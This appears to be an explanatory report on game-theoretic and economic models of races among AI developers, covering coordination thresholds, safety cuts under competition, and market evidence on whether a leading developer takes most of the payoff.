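# Winner-take-all races among AI developers: can enough of them agree to hold back?

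## What is a winner-take-all race, and what is a coordination threshold?

A winner-take-all race is a contest in which whoever finishes first gets most of the payoff. Economists have long studied such races between companies competing for a patent. Many people now describe the development of very powerful AI this way, because the first developer to build it might gain a commercial or military lead that nobody else could close. A developer that expects this has a reason to hurry, and hurrying leaves less time to make its systems safe. A coordination threshold is a point at which holding back starts to make sense, because enough rivals hold back too, the danger is great enough, or each developer is confident enough about what the others will do.

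The race has few contestants. A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability, and the American ones include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. States also compete, above all the United States and China. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, treat the race as one between two rival states because very few places have the computing infrastructure and the talent. They also mention the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced investments of over 53 billion dollars on a path to superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people in virtually all economically relevant work. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company and each country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow"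 the acceleration of AI.

Each contestant chooses between racing and restraint. Restraint here means giving up some speed for safety, by slowing down, pausing or spending more on precautions. Real developers can choose how much speed to give up, but two options are enough to show the structure of the problem.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

In this example, two developers choose at the same time. The table lists the developer's payoff first and its rival's second. The numbers are invented, and a higher number just means a better result.

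| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Developer races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the rival holds back, the developer gets 3 by holding back and 4 by racing. If the rival races, the developer gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. Racing is better either way, so the developer does not need to guess what its rival will do. The same reasoning applies to the rival, so both race and each gets 1, when each could have had 3 if both had held back.

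Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed such puzzles at the RAND Corporation in 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, and Albert Tucker gave them the name and the story of two accomplices in separate cells. Whatever the other does, each accomplice does better by confessing, yet both would do better if both kept silent than if both confessed. It is the best-known example of a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain if all cooperated but each has a reason not to.

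A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. Such an outcome is stable, but not necessarily good. Mutual racing is a Nash equilibrium because a developer that stops alone lowers its payoff from 1 to 0. Mutual restraint is not, because a developer that starts racing alone raises its payoff from 3 to 4.

Some races are not dilemmas, because racing suits everybody. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives an example in which two developers who both cut corners earn 2 each per round, while two careful ones earn 1 each. Game theorists call this Deadlock. But the paper also adds a risk that builds up over the whole race and can make a reckless developer lose everything. With that risk included, two players who are always safe can expect 59 points each, and two who are always unsafe can each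 expect 68 multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster. Safety is the better joint policy if the chance of disaster is above 9 in 68, or about 13 per cent. Somebody who thinks the chance is well below that sees no collective action problem to solve.

Danger can also change the game in a more hopeful direction. If a disaster set off by one racing developer would hurt that developer too, the payoff to a lone racer in the table might fall from 4 to 2, with the other payoffs unchanged. Each developer would then do best to hold back if the other holds back, getting 3 rather than 2, but would still do best to race if the other races, getting 1 rather than 0. So the game would have two Nash equilibria, one where both hold back and one where both race, and both developers would prefer the first.

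This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt after a passage in Rousseau in which two hunters can bring down a stag together, but either can desert and catch a hare alone. Each player's best choice depends on what it believes the other will do. Let p be the probability that the rival restrains. Restraint then yields 3p on average, and racing yields 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so restraint is better when p is above one half. In the original prisoner's dilemma, restraint yields 3p and racing yields 1 + 3p, so racing is better by one point however much the developer trusts its rival.

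Cooperating in an assurance game can still require a lot of confidence in the other player. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's hunting example, a shared stag is worth 4, a hare is worth 3 and a failed stag hunt is worth nothing. A hunter should therefore go for the stag only if the partner is more than 75% likely to do the same.

Researchers disagree about which of the two games describes AI. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) consider rival states and at one stage use the same numbers as the table above. They then cut the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3, because they doubt that the winner could dominate everybody else, and raise the payoff to mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because cooperation would bring benefits of its own. These changes produce an assurance game. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) also find that a race to superintelligence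 is an assurance game, and they conclude that the task is to build enough mutual confidence. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues instead that under certain conditions, which AI development appears to meet, the only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to accelerate, even though everyone would prefer coordinated restraint. It adds that decision-makers may treat falling behind as a certain and immediate catastrophe and an AI disaster as only a possible future one, which would make them race harder.

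The two camps agree on the logic but disagree about whether a developer gains more from racing alone than from everyone holding back. Putting numbers in a payoff table cannot settle that. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of their payoffs is meaningful. The order determines which game the developers are playing, but how confident a developer in an assurance game must be that others will hold back depends on the size of the gaps between the payoffs.

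### Participation, risk and belief

Writers on AI races use the word "threshold" for at least three different things.

The participation threshold is the smallest number of developers whose joint restraint leaves each of them better off than if all raced. The idea comes from the economist Thomas Schelling's *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973), which begins with ice hockey players who thought it foolish to play without a helmet but would not wear one unless the league made everybody do so. Schelling extended the prisoner's dilemma to many players and asked how large a group must be before its members gain by holding back together while everyone else carries on as before.

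In an invented example with five developers, each one that restrains itself loses 2.5 points but makes all five, itself included, 1 point safer. One developer acting alone loses 1.5 points overall. Two acting together lose 0.5 each. Three gain 0.5 each, so the participation threshold is three. The two developers outside that group gain 3 each. They are free riders, because they benefit from others' restraint without restraining themselves. Reaching the threshold makes an agreement worth having, but it doesn't give members a reason to stay, because one that quit the group of three would raise its gain from 0.5 to 2.

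The risk threshold is the level of shared danger above which restraint can be in a developer's own interest. Suppose that mutual restraint is safe, but that if even one developer races, there is a probability r of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. A developer that races alone then expects 4(1 − r) instead of 4, which is less than the 3 from mutual restraint once r exceeds one quarter. As r rises past that level, the prisoner's dilemma between the developers becomes an assurance game. Roussel and colleagues work out two such thresholds for each state, one above which it prefers to pause if its rival pauses, and another above which it would pause even if its rival raced. Their thresholds measure how severe the loss of control of the AI would be, not how likely it is.

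Finally, the belief threshold is how confident a developer must be that its rivals will hold back before holding back is its own best choice. In the assurance game above, it was one half. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) analyzes a more elaborate version in which two firms each fear that the other might irrationally never stop. It divides the firms' trust in each other into low, medium and high zones, whose borders depend on how quickly each firm can observe the other's actions.

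These thresholds are easy to confuse because they change together. If the disaster in the example can happen when both developers race as well as when only one does, the payoff to each when both race falls from 1 to 1 − r, and the belief threshold is (1 − r) / 3r. As the risk of disaster rises, a developer needs less confidence that its rival will hold back for restraint to be worthwhile. With a 25 per cent chance of disaster, it would have to be certain that its rival will hold back. With a 40 per cent chance of disaster, even odds are enough, and with a 50 per cent chance, odds of one in three are enough.

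When an agreement works only if everyone keeps to it, adding participants also makes it harder for each to trust that the rest will comply. With five developers, each must believe that the other four will all hold back. If each of those four independently has a 50 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that all four do is one in sixteen. For that chance to reach one half, each would have to be about 84 per cent likely to hold back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that in cases like this only "a very trusting fool" would think it rational to cooperate.

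Crossing one threshold therefore doesn't guarantee crossing another. A frightening accident might convince every developer that racing is too dangerous without giving any of them a reason to trust the others. Three developers out of five might sign a pact that would benefit all three, while each privately expects the other two to cheat. Terminology also varies. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses "safety threshold" to mean the level of capability that safety research and institutions can cope with at a given moment. This benchmark for the technology changes over time and does not directly concern who must join a pact or whom to trust.

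### Five factors that make cooperation easier

Three researchers then at OpenAI made an early attempt to apply this reasoning to AI companies. Their paper, *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), argues that competition could push companies to invest less in safety than they would like. It defines cooperation as keeping up an acceptable level of that investment on the understanding that others will too, so companies can cooperate on safety and still compete in research. The paper also argues that some collective action problems are better left unsolved. A price war, for example, hurts sellers but helps their customers, and antitrust law exists partly to preserve that kind of competition. A race to the bottom on safety is different because it hurts the public as well as the companies.

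They named five factors that make cooperation more likely. The first is high trust, meaning a high p, the probability a company assigns to its rival's cooperation. The other four correspond to the payoffs in the table. Shared upside is the value of both companies holding back. Low exposure means a company loses little if it holds back and its rival does not. Low advantage means it gains little by racing while its rival holds back. Shared downside is the harm if both race.

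In the assurance game, the belief threshold falls from one half to one third if any one of four payoffs changes: mutual restraint pays 4 instead of 3, racing alone pays 1 instead of 2, restraining alone pays 0.5 instead of 0, or mutual racing pays 0.5 instead of 1. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing alone pays 4 and mutual restraint pays 3, so a company will race even if it is certain its rival will hold back. Trust can help only once mutual restraint pays more than racing alone, which requires raising the first payoff (the upside) or cutting the second (the advantage).

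When the leading companies are close together, Askell and colleagues noted, each has more to gain by abandoning restraint, and so more reason to expect that the others will. Disagreement about risk has a similar effect. A company that thinks its systems are harmless sees little danger in pressing on, and more cautious companies, knowing this, hesitate to slow down. Fines and legal liability help by reducing what a company gains from neglecting safety, and customers who pay more for safer products increase what it gains from taking care. A company that can show it is holding back also gives its rivals a reason to do the same. Because companies that are visibly suspicious of their rivals make those rivals suspicious too, Askell and colleagues emphasize being open about intentions and actions.

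They acknowledged that their table simplifies the problem. It describes a single choice, but real companies deal with each other repeatedly and can reward or punish past behavior, so a one-off game probably makes the outlook seem too bleak. They also assumed at least a moderate advantage to being first, though they noted that companies entering a market later sometimes do better. Other simplifications make the problem look easier than it is. A company may underinvest in safety without having decided to, and its rivals may be unable to tell whether it has kept its word. The table also treats safety as a yes-or-no choice, when a company actually decides how much to spend on it and can cut that amount a little at a time.

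## Why does racing for one prize lead developers to cut safety?

A company that can cut its safety spending gradually has to weigh each cut against how much it raises the company's chance of winning. In the 1970s and 1980s, economists studied the value of such an increase in models of firms racing for a patent. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, modeled a race in which each firm pays for research that could succeed at any moment, and the first to succeed takes the whole prize. A firm's chance of winning is its share of all the research effort in the race, so part of what it gains by trying harder comes from lowering its rivals' chances. Society gets nothing from that part, but firms pay for it anyway, so together they spend too much. When more firms join, each spends less, but the invention still tends to arrive sooner because more firms are working on it. Dasgupta and Stiglitz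 (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, also found that competition could make research faster than is best for society.

How hard the firms compete depends on the gap between them. In *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), Harris and Vickers found that the leader tries harder than the follower, and that effort rises as the gap closes. Sometimes the follower gives up. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues considered a race whose prize is too small to cover both firms' costs if neither quits. If the follower can never overtake, even a tiny lead drives it out, because both firms can foresee that it will eventually have to quit. If it can leap ahead, through an early breakthrough or because the leader learns of its progress late, firms that are nearly even compete hard, and the follower drops out only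 when the leader is far ahead. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (1985), Harris and Vickers found that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival.

A firm that loses a patent race has wasted its research budget, but a developer that loses a race to very powerful AI could also be a victim of the winner's mistakes. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, compare this with the building of the first atomic bomb. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a fusion reaction could ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth, and privately urged the American government to delay while scientists did more calculations and tests. Their calculations showed that such a disaster was improbable. But Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the government favored speed over safety partly because it did not know how much progress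 Germany had made toward a bomb.

### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) added a shared danger to the race. The report, written for the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, appeared in a journal in 2016, and several later models of AI races build on it.

Each developer in the model has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Since capability and safety are on the same scale, a developer that is 0.3 ahead in capability can choose 0.3 more safety than its rival and still tie.

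A developer gets 1 if it wins with an AI that works, and every developer gets 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins and its AI works, the developer gets 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity", or how much the developer minds losing. At e = 0 it does not care who wins, while at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Even without ill will, e is close to 1 in a winner-take-all race because the losers get so little.

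Suppose that everybody's capability is public and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by choosing less than s − Δ. Its AI would then work with a probability of just under s − Δ, so that is what winning is worth to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), the chance that the leader's AI works multiplied by the value of a rival's success. The runner-up therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

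s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), or s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing the race, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, capped at 1.

With a lead of 0.3 and e = 1, the leader's safety is 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70%. With the same lead and e = 0.5, its safety is 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40%. The leader could not go higher without giving the runner-up a reason to undercut it. If the leader tried 0.8, for example, the runner-up could win with a safety level just under 0.5, which is better than the 0.4 it would get by losing. If e were 0.3 or less, the leader could choose complete safety and still win.

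The leader wins in all of these cases, but it still cuts safety because a more careful leader would lose to a less careful rival. The smaller its lead, the more it cuts, just as firms in a patent race work harder when the gap between them is smaller. Two developers that are exactly level take no precautions unless e is 0.

### How rivals, enmity and information change the risk

To find the average risk, Armstrong and colleagues drew each developer's capability at random from between 0 and a maximum, µ. A high µ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners. They compared three conditions: nobody knows anybody's capability, even its own; each developer knows only its own; or everybody knows everybody's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 2:

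| Developers | Enmity (e) | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everybody knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

When developers have no information, all n of them choose the same safety level s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one developer cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth se more to it than losing, where e is its enmity towards the others. The cut also adds ε to the risk in the cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en), so safety falls as enmity or the number of developers rises. When developers have full information, adding more of them does harm by shrinking the leader's lead. The average gap between the best and second-best developers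 is µ/(n + 1), which is µ/3 with two developers and µ/6 with five.

Knowing more about capabilities adds to the danger because developers can tell when cutting safety would help them win. A developer that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak. But a weak developer wins only if all the others are weak too, which seldom happens when capability matters much more than risk-taking (a high µ). If all capabilities are public, two strong developers will also cut safety whenever their capabilities are close. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers in 2013 were close to knowing nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Companies that sell competing models know far more, since they can test each other's.

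These patterns have exceptions. When µ and e are both 0.5, two developers run a 67% risk if they know each other's capability and a 78% risk if each knows only its own. Adding developers can also lower the risk slightly. With µ at 4, e at 0.5 and each developer knowing only its own capability, the risk is 4.7% with two developers and 4.0% with five, because the winner of a larger field is less likely to have low capability.

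The conclusion that information makes a race more dangerous also depends on assuming that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues include luck in their model, so a lead of 0.3 might give a 57% chance of winning in a race that depends mostly on luck, or 95% in a more decisive one. They found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. Making capabilities public was riskier than keeping them private only when the race was highly decisive. In other races, rivals competed less when they learned they were far apart, and this benefit outweighed the harm when they learned they were close.

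This is fairly good news for anyone trying to arrange a pact, because developers can hardly hold each other to restraint without learning something about each other's progress. But knowing how far along a rival is differs from knowing whether it is keeping a promise, and neither model covers the second kind of knowledge because neither includes promises.

### How realistic are the assumptions?

Like Askell and colleagues' table, the model describes a single choice. Armstrong and colleagues suggested that real developers might reach the same result gradually, with each cutting safety a little in response to the others' cuts. But, as *Racing to Ruin* points out, a one-off model leaves out how developers observe each other and coordinate over time, and a firm may have a reason to stop first if its rival will see it stop.

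Armstrong and colleagues also assumed that every safety measure slows development. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) agrees that building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks, is "faster and easier" without regard for safety. It adds that a race would take time and resources away from research on keeping such systems under control. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should instead encourage companies to prevent many kinds of accident, because customers want products that work reliably, which makes spending on safety hard to separate from spending on quality. It makes an exception for catastrophic risks, and cites a growing number of reports that leading companies have rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities.

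So s is best read as the precautions that customers do not reward. A company could spend more every year on making its AI models reliable and still have a low s if it skipped the slow checks that might reveal a rare but disastrous fault. A company's total safety spending would not show whether the race model applies to it.

Finally, the model assumes that a disaster hurts everybody equally, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes. The result changes considerably if a disaster ruins only the developer that causes it. With e at 0.5, the loser then gets 0.5 whether the winner succeeds or causes a disaster, so the runner-up has less to gain from overtaking. By the same comparison as before, a leader with an advantage of 0.3 can raise its safety from 0.6 to 0.8.

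Developers have less reason to be careful when everyone shares the harm, because staying out of the race does not protect them from it. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the size of the catastrophic risk has no effect on whether a developer waits or deploys, and in a "suicide region" developers rush ahead even though they expect to lose by it. The paper finds that well-designed private liability can deter unsafe deployment, even when the risk is existential. Under liability, the harm is no longer shared equally, because whoever causes it bears more of the cost.

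Emery-Xu and colleagues dropped a related assumption, that only the winner's precautions matter. If the loser's project can also cause a disaster, each side can free-ride on the other's precautions. In their model, the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's precautions matter more compared with the winner's.

### Why crowded races favor speed

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide a limited budget between speed, which improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which reduces the chance that AGI brings catastrophe but delays its arrival. In the model, when the same total resources are spread over more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

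They also found that once the number of firms passes a critical point, the expected value of reaching AGI turns from positive to negative, even for the winner. The firms still race "because other firms are racing," Dziuda explained in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three authors work. A catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had stayed in the market, so it may as well try to win.

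An example with invented numbers shows how this can be rational. Suppose AGI has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe that takes 10 points from every firm, and a 60% chance of success, which gives 6 points to the winner alone. The winner's expected result is 3.6 − 4, a loss of 0.4 points, while a firm that lets another win can expect to lose 4. Each firm would therefore rather win than lose, yet all of them would do better if nobody built AGI. A chief executive who warns about AI while spending billions on it may therefore be sincere. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that some firms may support regulation because common rules would reduce the pressure on them to sacrifice safety.

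The critical number also matters for policy. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer. It also makes AGI safer when there are few firms, because they put enough of the extra money into precautions, but more dangerous when there are many. Limiting computing power could therefore backfire in a small industry, and Dziuda suggested combining limits on the number of competitors with support for those that remain. The model also gives some support to a cautious government project. All of this depends on the model's assumption that the reward for coming first is very large.

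### How much of the speed comes from the contest?

Developers might go too fast even without a prize for coming first, because they are impatient for the benefits and because some of the danger falls on others. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tried to separate these motives and estimate the size of each.

The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers divide their computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers. Delay gives safety research more time to make every later system less dangerous, and an extra year cuts the danger at each later stage by almost two thirds. But delay also means living longer with systems that are already dangerous. Gan took the main starting figures from a worked example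 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, with half of their computing power going to capability research, the developers get through the takeoff period in 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe.

Gan then calculated the value of a month, which is roughly the percentage by which one more month of delay would raise the chance of survival. At full speed it is 8.3%, so a month's delay would raise a 25% chance to about 27%, but racing developers turn the delay down.

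The reason is in what each of them counts. A developer that arrives a month earlier puts all three at risk, but takes account only of the threat to its own business, which is a third of the total harm. In return it gains 0.25% because money is worth more sooner, and 2.5% from a better chance at the prize. It will keep speeding up until a third of the value of a month equals those gains, which add up to 2.75%. The value of a month at that point is three times as much, or about 8.3%. Gan calls this the developer's hurdle for accepting delay and writes it as

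Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. With three developers, the hurdle divides into 0.25% for impatience, 0.5% for ignoring the harm to others and 7.5% for the contest.

A common rule would set all three developers the same pace, the one that maximizes their joint payoff. One of them would win the prize at any pace, so their only reason to hurry would be impatience.

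| | Hurdle for a month's delay | Computing power used for capability research | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| Racing, but counting the full harm of its own speed | 2.75% | 3.1% | 33% |
| Racing, but with no reward for arriving early | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |

The common rule lengthens the takeoff period from 18 months to 69. Even if it could delay the end by at most 12 months, the risk would still fall to 47%.

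Removing the contest first closes 63 of the 69 percentage points of risk between racing and the common rule, or about 91% of the gap. The contest's share depends on the order of the changes. If developers first start counting the harm they ignore, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest then closes only 39% of the original gap. The order matters because the two motives multiply each other, so a developer that counts a third of the harm will run three times as much risk for the same improvement in its odds. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap.

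This result comes partly from how Gan set up the model. Gan assumed that racing developers would put half their computing power into research, then chose the strength of the contest that would make them do so. The contest therefore had to account for whatever the other motives didn't. The exercise does show that impatience and ignored harm add up to a hurdle of only 0.75%, which is far too low to explain such a fast race if the danger is really 75%.

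The contest accounts for less of the hurry when the danger is smaller. Its average share falls to 44% at a 25% risk of catastrophe, and below about 12% developers would go at least that fast without any contest. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report median risks of 5 to 10%. Those surveys did not ask about a full-speed takeoff, which should be more dangerous, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, someone who puts the risk that low should expect developers to hurry even if coming first brought no special reward.

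The contest in the main calculation is also milder than a pure winner-take-all race, because a developer a full year ahead of two level rivals has only a 55% chance of the prize. If a head start counted for twice as much, developers would put 95% of their computing power into research, the most the model allows, and the risk would be 81%. If it counted for half as much, they would put 8% into research and the risk would be 49%. The results therefore depend heavily on how large the advantage of coming first really is.

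Gan's model fixes safety research at 5% of computing power, so its developers endanger each other by leaving too little time for safety work rather than by cutting its budget. If all three had to put 25% into safety, they would raise capability research from 50% to 75%, and the risk would fall only to 54%. If they also had to follow a common rule on speed, the risk would fall to 4%.

In this model, each developer races harder when there are more competitors. Two developers use 11% of their computing power for research and run a 53% risk, while four use 95% and run an 81% risk. Each developer keeps all of its own computing power when another joins, whereas the firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model share a fixed pool. The calculation also assumes that adding a developer does not by itself add danger. If each new developer brings its own danger, developers may race less hard as their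 number grows, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one developer to five.

If every developer published its capability findings at once, nobody could get ahead, and each would slow to the pace of the common rule. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing a rival's capability can make a race more dangerous, but in this case rivals could also use what they learn, so nobody would have a lead to defend. Gan acknowledges that real releases fall short of this because they come late, companies keep some work private, and foreign rivals can read them too.

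The two 2026 models differ on how much one developer can achieve by holding back alone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect other firms to slow down if one convincingly commits to caution. In Gan's model, the response to a small slowdown depends on the prize. With three developers, rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what each developer keeps regardless of who wins, and speed up if it is worth less. A drastic slowdown has a clearer effect. If one developer cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is about a quarter of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three.

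Even if all three promised to follow the rule, they would not keep to it without enforcement. At that slow pace, another month of delay is worth only 0.25%, far below a racing developer's hurdle, so each would gain by speeding up again. For the same reason, Gan expects that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence will not slow the race. That September 2026 pact is voluntary and covers safety controls but not speed.

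## Does the leader in AI really take most of the payoff?

In Gan's model, developers hurry mostly because of the prize for arriving first, so it matters a lot whether that prize exists. "Winner takes all" can mean three things, any of which could be true without the others: the leading company takes most of the market, its lead grows because its AI speeds up its research, or its lead turns into lasting military or political power.

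### Does one company take the market?

A company pays to train a model once, however many customers use it, so the company with the most customers can have the lowest training cost per customer. Success can also reinforce itself through a loop that You and Bye (2026) describe in *An update on AI's most important number*, in which better AI brings in revenue, revenue buys computing power, and computing power makes better AI. If that loop were strong enough, an early lead would become permanent.

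OpenAI took an early lead with the launch of ChatGPT in 2022 but later lost it. Anthropic's run rate, meaning recent revenue extrapolated to a full year, grew from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025. By the end of July 2026 it had reportedly reached $65 billion, when OpenAI's was a little over $40 billion. The gap then widened. Anthropic's run rate was about $81 billion at the end of October (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that OpenAI's was roughly $50 billion a month later and had not grown for two months. These figures overstate Anthropic's lead because, as You and Bye point out, Anthropic counts the full price when a customer buys through a cloud platform, while OpenAI counts only its own cut.

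No company has most of the market. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic took 31.4% of the world's revenue from large language models, OpenAI 29.0%, Google 12.1% and Microsoft 7.2%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global LLM Adoption and Revenue Snapshot*. The ranking by users is different. ChatGPT had 46.4% of the users of AI assistants at the end of May, Google's Gemini 27.7% and Anthropic's Claude 10.3%, according to Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026).

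Many businesses also buy from more than one developer. The venture capital firm a16z cites a panel of about 1,000 companies in which around 85% used OpenAI and 55% used Anthropic, so at least about 40% used both. In *Three Strategic Bets on AI’s Future*, Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues (2026) found that when one company launched a model, its rivals gained users too, and concluded that the market is not zero-sum. But in a market growing this fast, a company can gain users and still lose market share, so their finding is weaker evidence than the change of leader.

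The company with the best model changes even more often. The top score on the capabilities index from the research group Epoch AI, an index that combines many tests, passed from OpenAI to Google in November 2025, back to OpenAI in December, to Google in February 2026 and to OpenAI again in March. The differences were smaller than the margins of error. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives the best OpenAI and Anthropic models the same score in late November.

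Revenue is not the same as payoff, though, and the leader is losing money. Nolan's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic fell back into an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026. Its net loss for the first nine months was $104 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion, although $94 billion of the loss was an accounting adjustment, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Landymore's *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026) reports that OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its latest quarter. Losses like these could mean that competition is holding prices down, which would suggest a market with several firms. They could also mean that each company is overspending now to win a large prize later, as Loury's patent racers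 do.

Prices help somewhat to tell these apart. If the leader could charge much more than its rivals for years without losing customers, that would point to a winner-take-all market. Anthropic has some of this power. In July 2026 it earned more than any competitor through one large service for switching between models, even though it charged more, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI' as it grabs most revenue*. But cheaper substitutes are improving. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of research on models that anyone can download, reports that in January 2025 the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 rivaled OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, but that the newer GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's growth.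 In December 2026 Amazon released another open model, Ergo, which early users have liked, Forlini reports.

How a company fares after falling behind would be the most telling evidence. In a winner-take-all market, its customers and investors would leave and it could not catch up, whereas in a market with room for several profitable firms, it would still earn enough to pay for its next model. OpenAI is now a test case. Forlini reports that it is struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round but, according to a source familiar with its finances, has $130 billion on its balance sheet. If OpenAI recovers, as Anthropic did from a much weaker position, the market will look much less like winner-take-all.

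### Does a lead grow by itself?

An evenly divided market would matter little if one company were about to pull away from the others. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes how that could happen. AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build even better ones, and the same cycle could extend to chip design and manufacturing. Researchers call the result an intelligence explosion. The paper argues that coding agents may already be an early stage of it, but also cites skeptics who reply that even brilliant ideas take time to get through procurement and production.

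This mechanism can widen a lead in progress without making it longer in time. Suppose one company is four months ahead of another, and its AI triples the speed of its research once it reaches a certain level of capability. In the next four months, the company makes as much progress as it used to make in a year. Then its rival reaches the same level and speeds up too. The lead is still four months, but each month now brings three times as much progress. For the lead to grow in months, something, such as a shortage of chips, must stop the rival from following the same path. If the rival can copy the leader's methods, the lead shrinks.

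The gap between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones, which anyone can download, gives an idea of how long a lead lasts. For each day, Epoch AI measured how far back it had to go to find a time when the best closed model was no better than that day's best open one, allowing for measurement error. The gap averaged four months between January and May 2026, compared with three months between January 2023 and October 2025. The 2026 average would be six months if an open model had to beat the closed model's score outright. In later tests, the gap was six to seven months for cyber capabilities and about seven for visual and spatial reasoning.

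The true gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Epoch AI suggests that developers of open models tune them more aggressively to public tests. It also notes that leading companies sometimes withhold their most capable models, so a company could be speeding up internally without its published scores showing it. Still, the measured gap is a few months and has widened only slightly, which fits a modest advantage for the leaders better than a runaway one.

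How much AI speeds up research inside a company is harder to judge, because writing code is only part of the work. Suppose coding takes half the time of a project and AI makes it ten times faster. The project then takes 55% as long as before, so research speeds up by a factor of about 1.8. The other half, which might be waiting for experiments to run, now takes most of the time. A better measure than coding speed would be how long a company needs to achieve a given improvement with its AI's help, compared with how long it would need without it.

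### Does a lead become lasting power?

Philosophers and strategists call a lead that lets its holder dominate everybody else a decisive strategic advantage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes how a state might get one. Superintelligent AI might cancel out a rival's nuclear weapons by finding its submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by building an impenetrable missile defense. The winner could then impose its will on other states. A deterrent that the other side can disarm is worth very little, unlike the second-best product in a market, which still sells.

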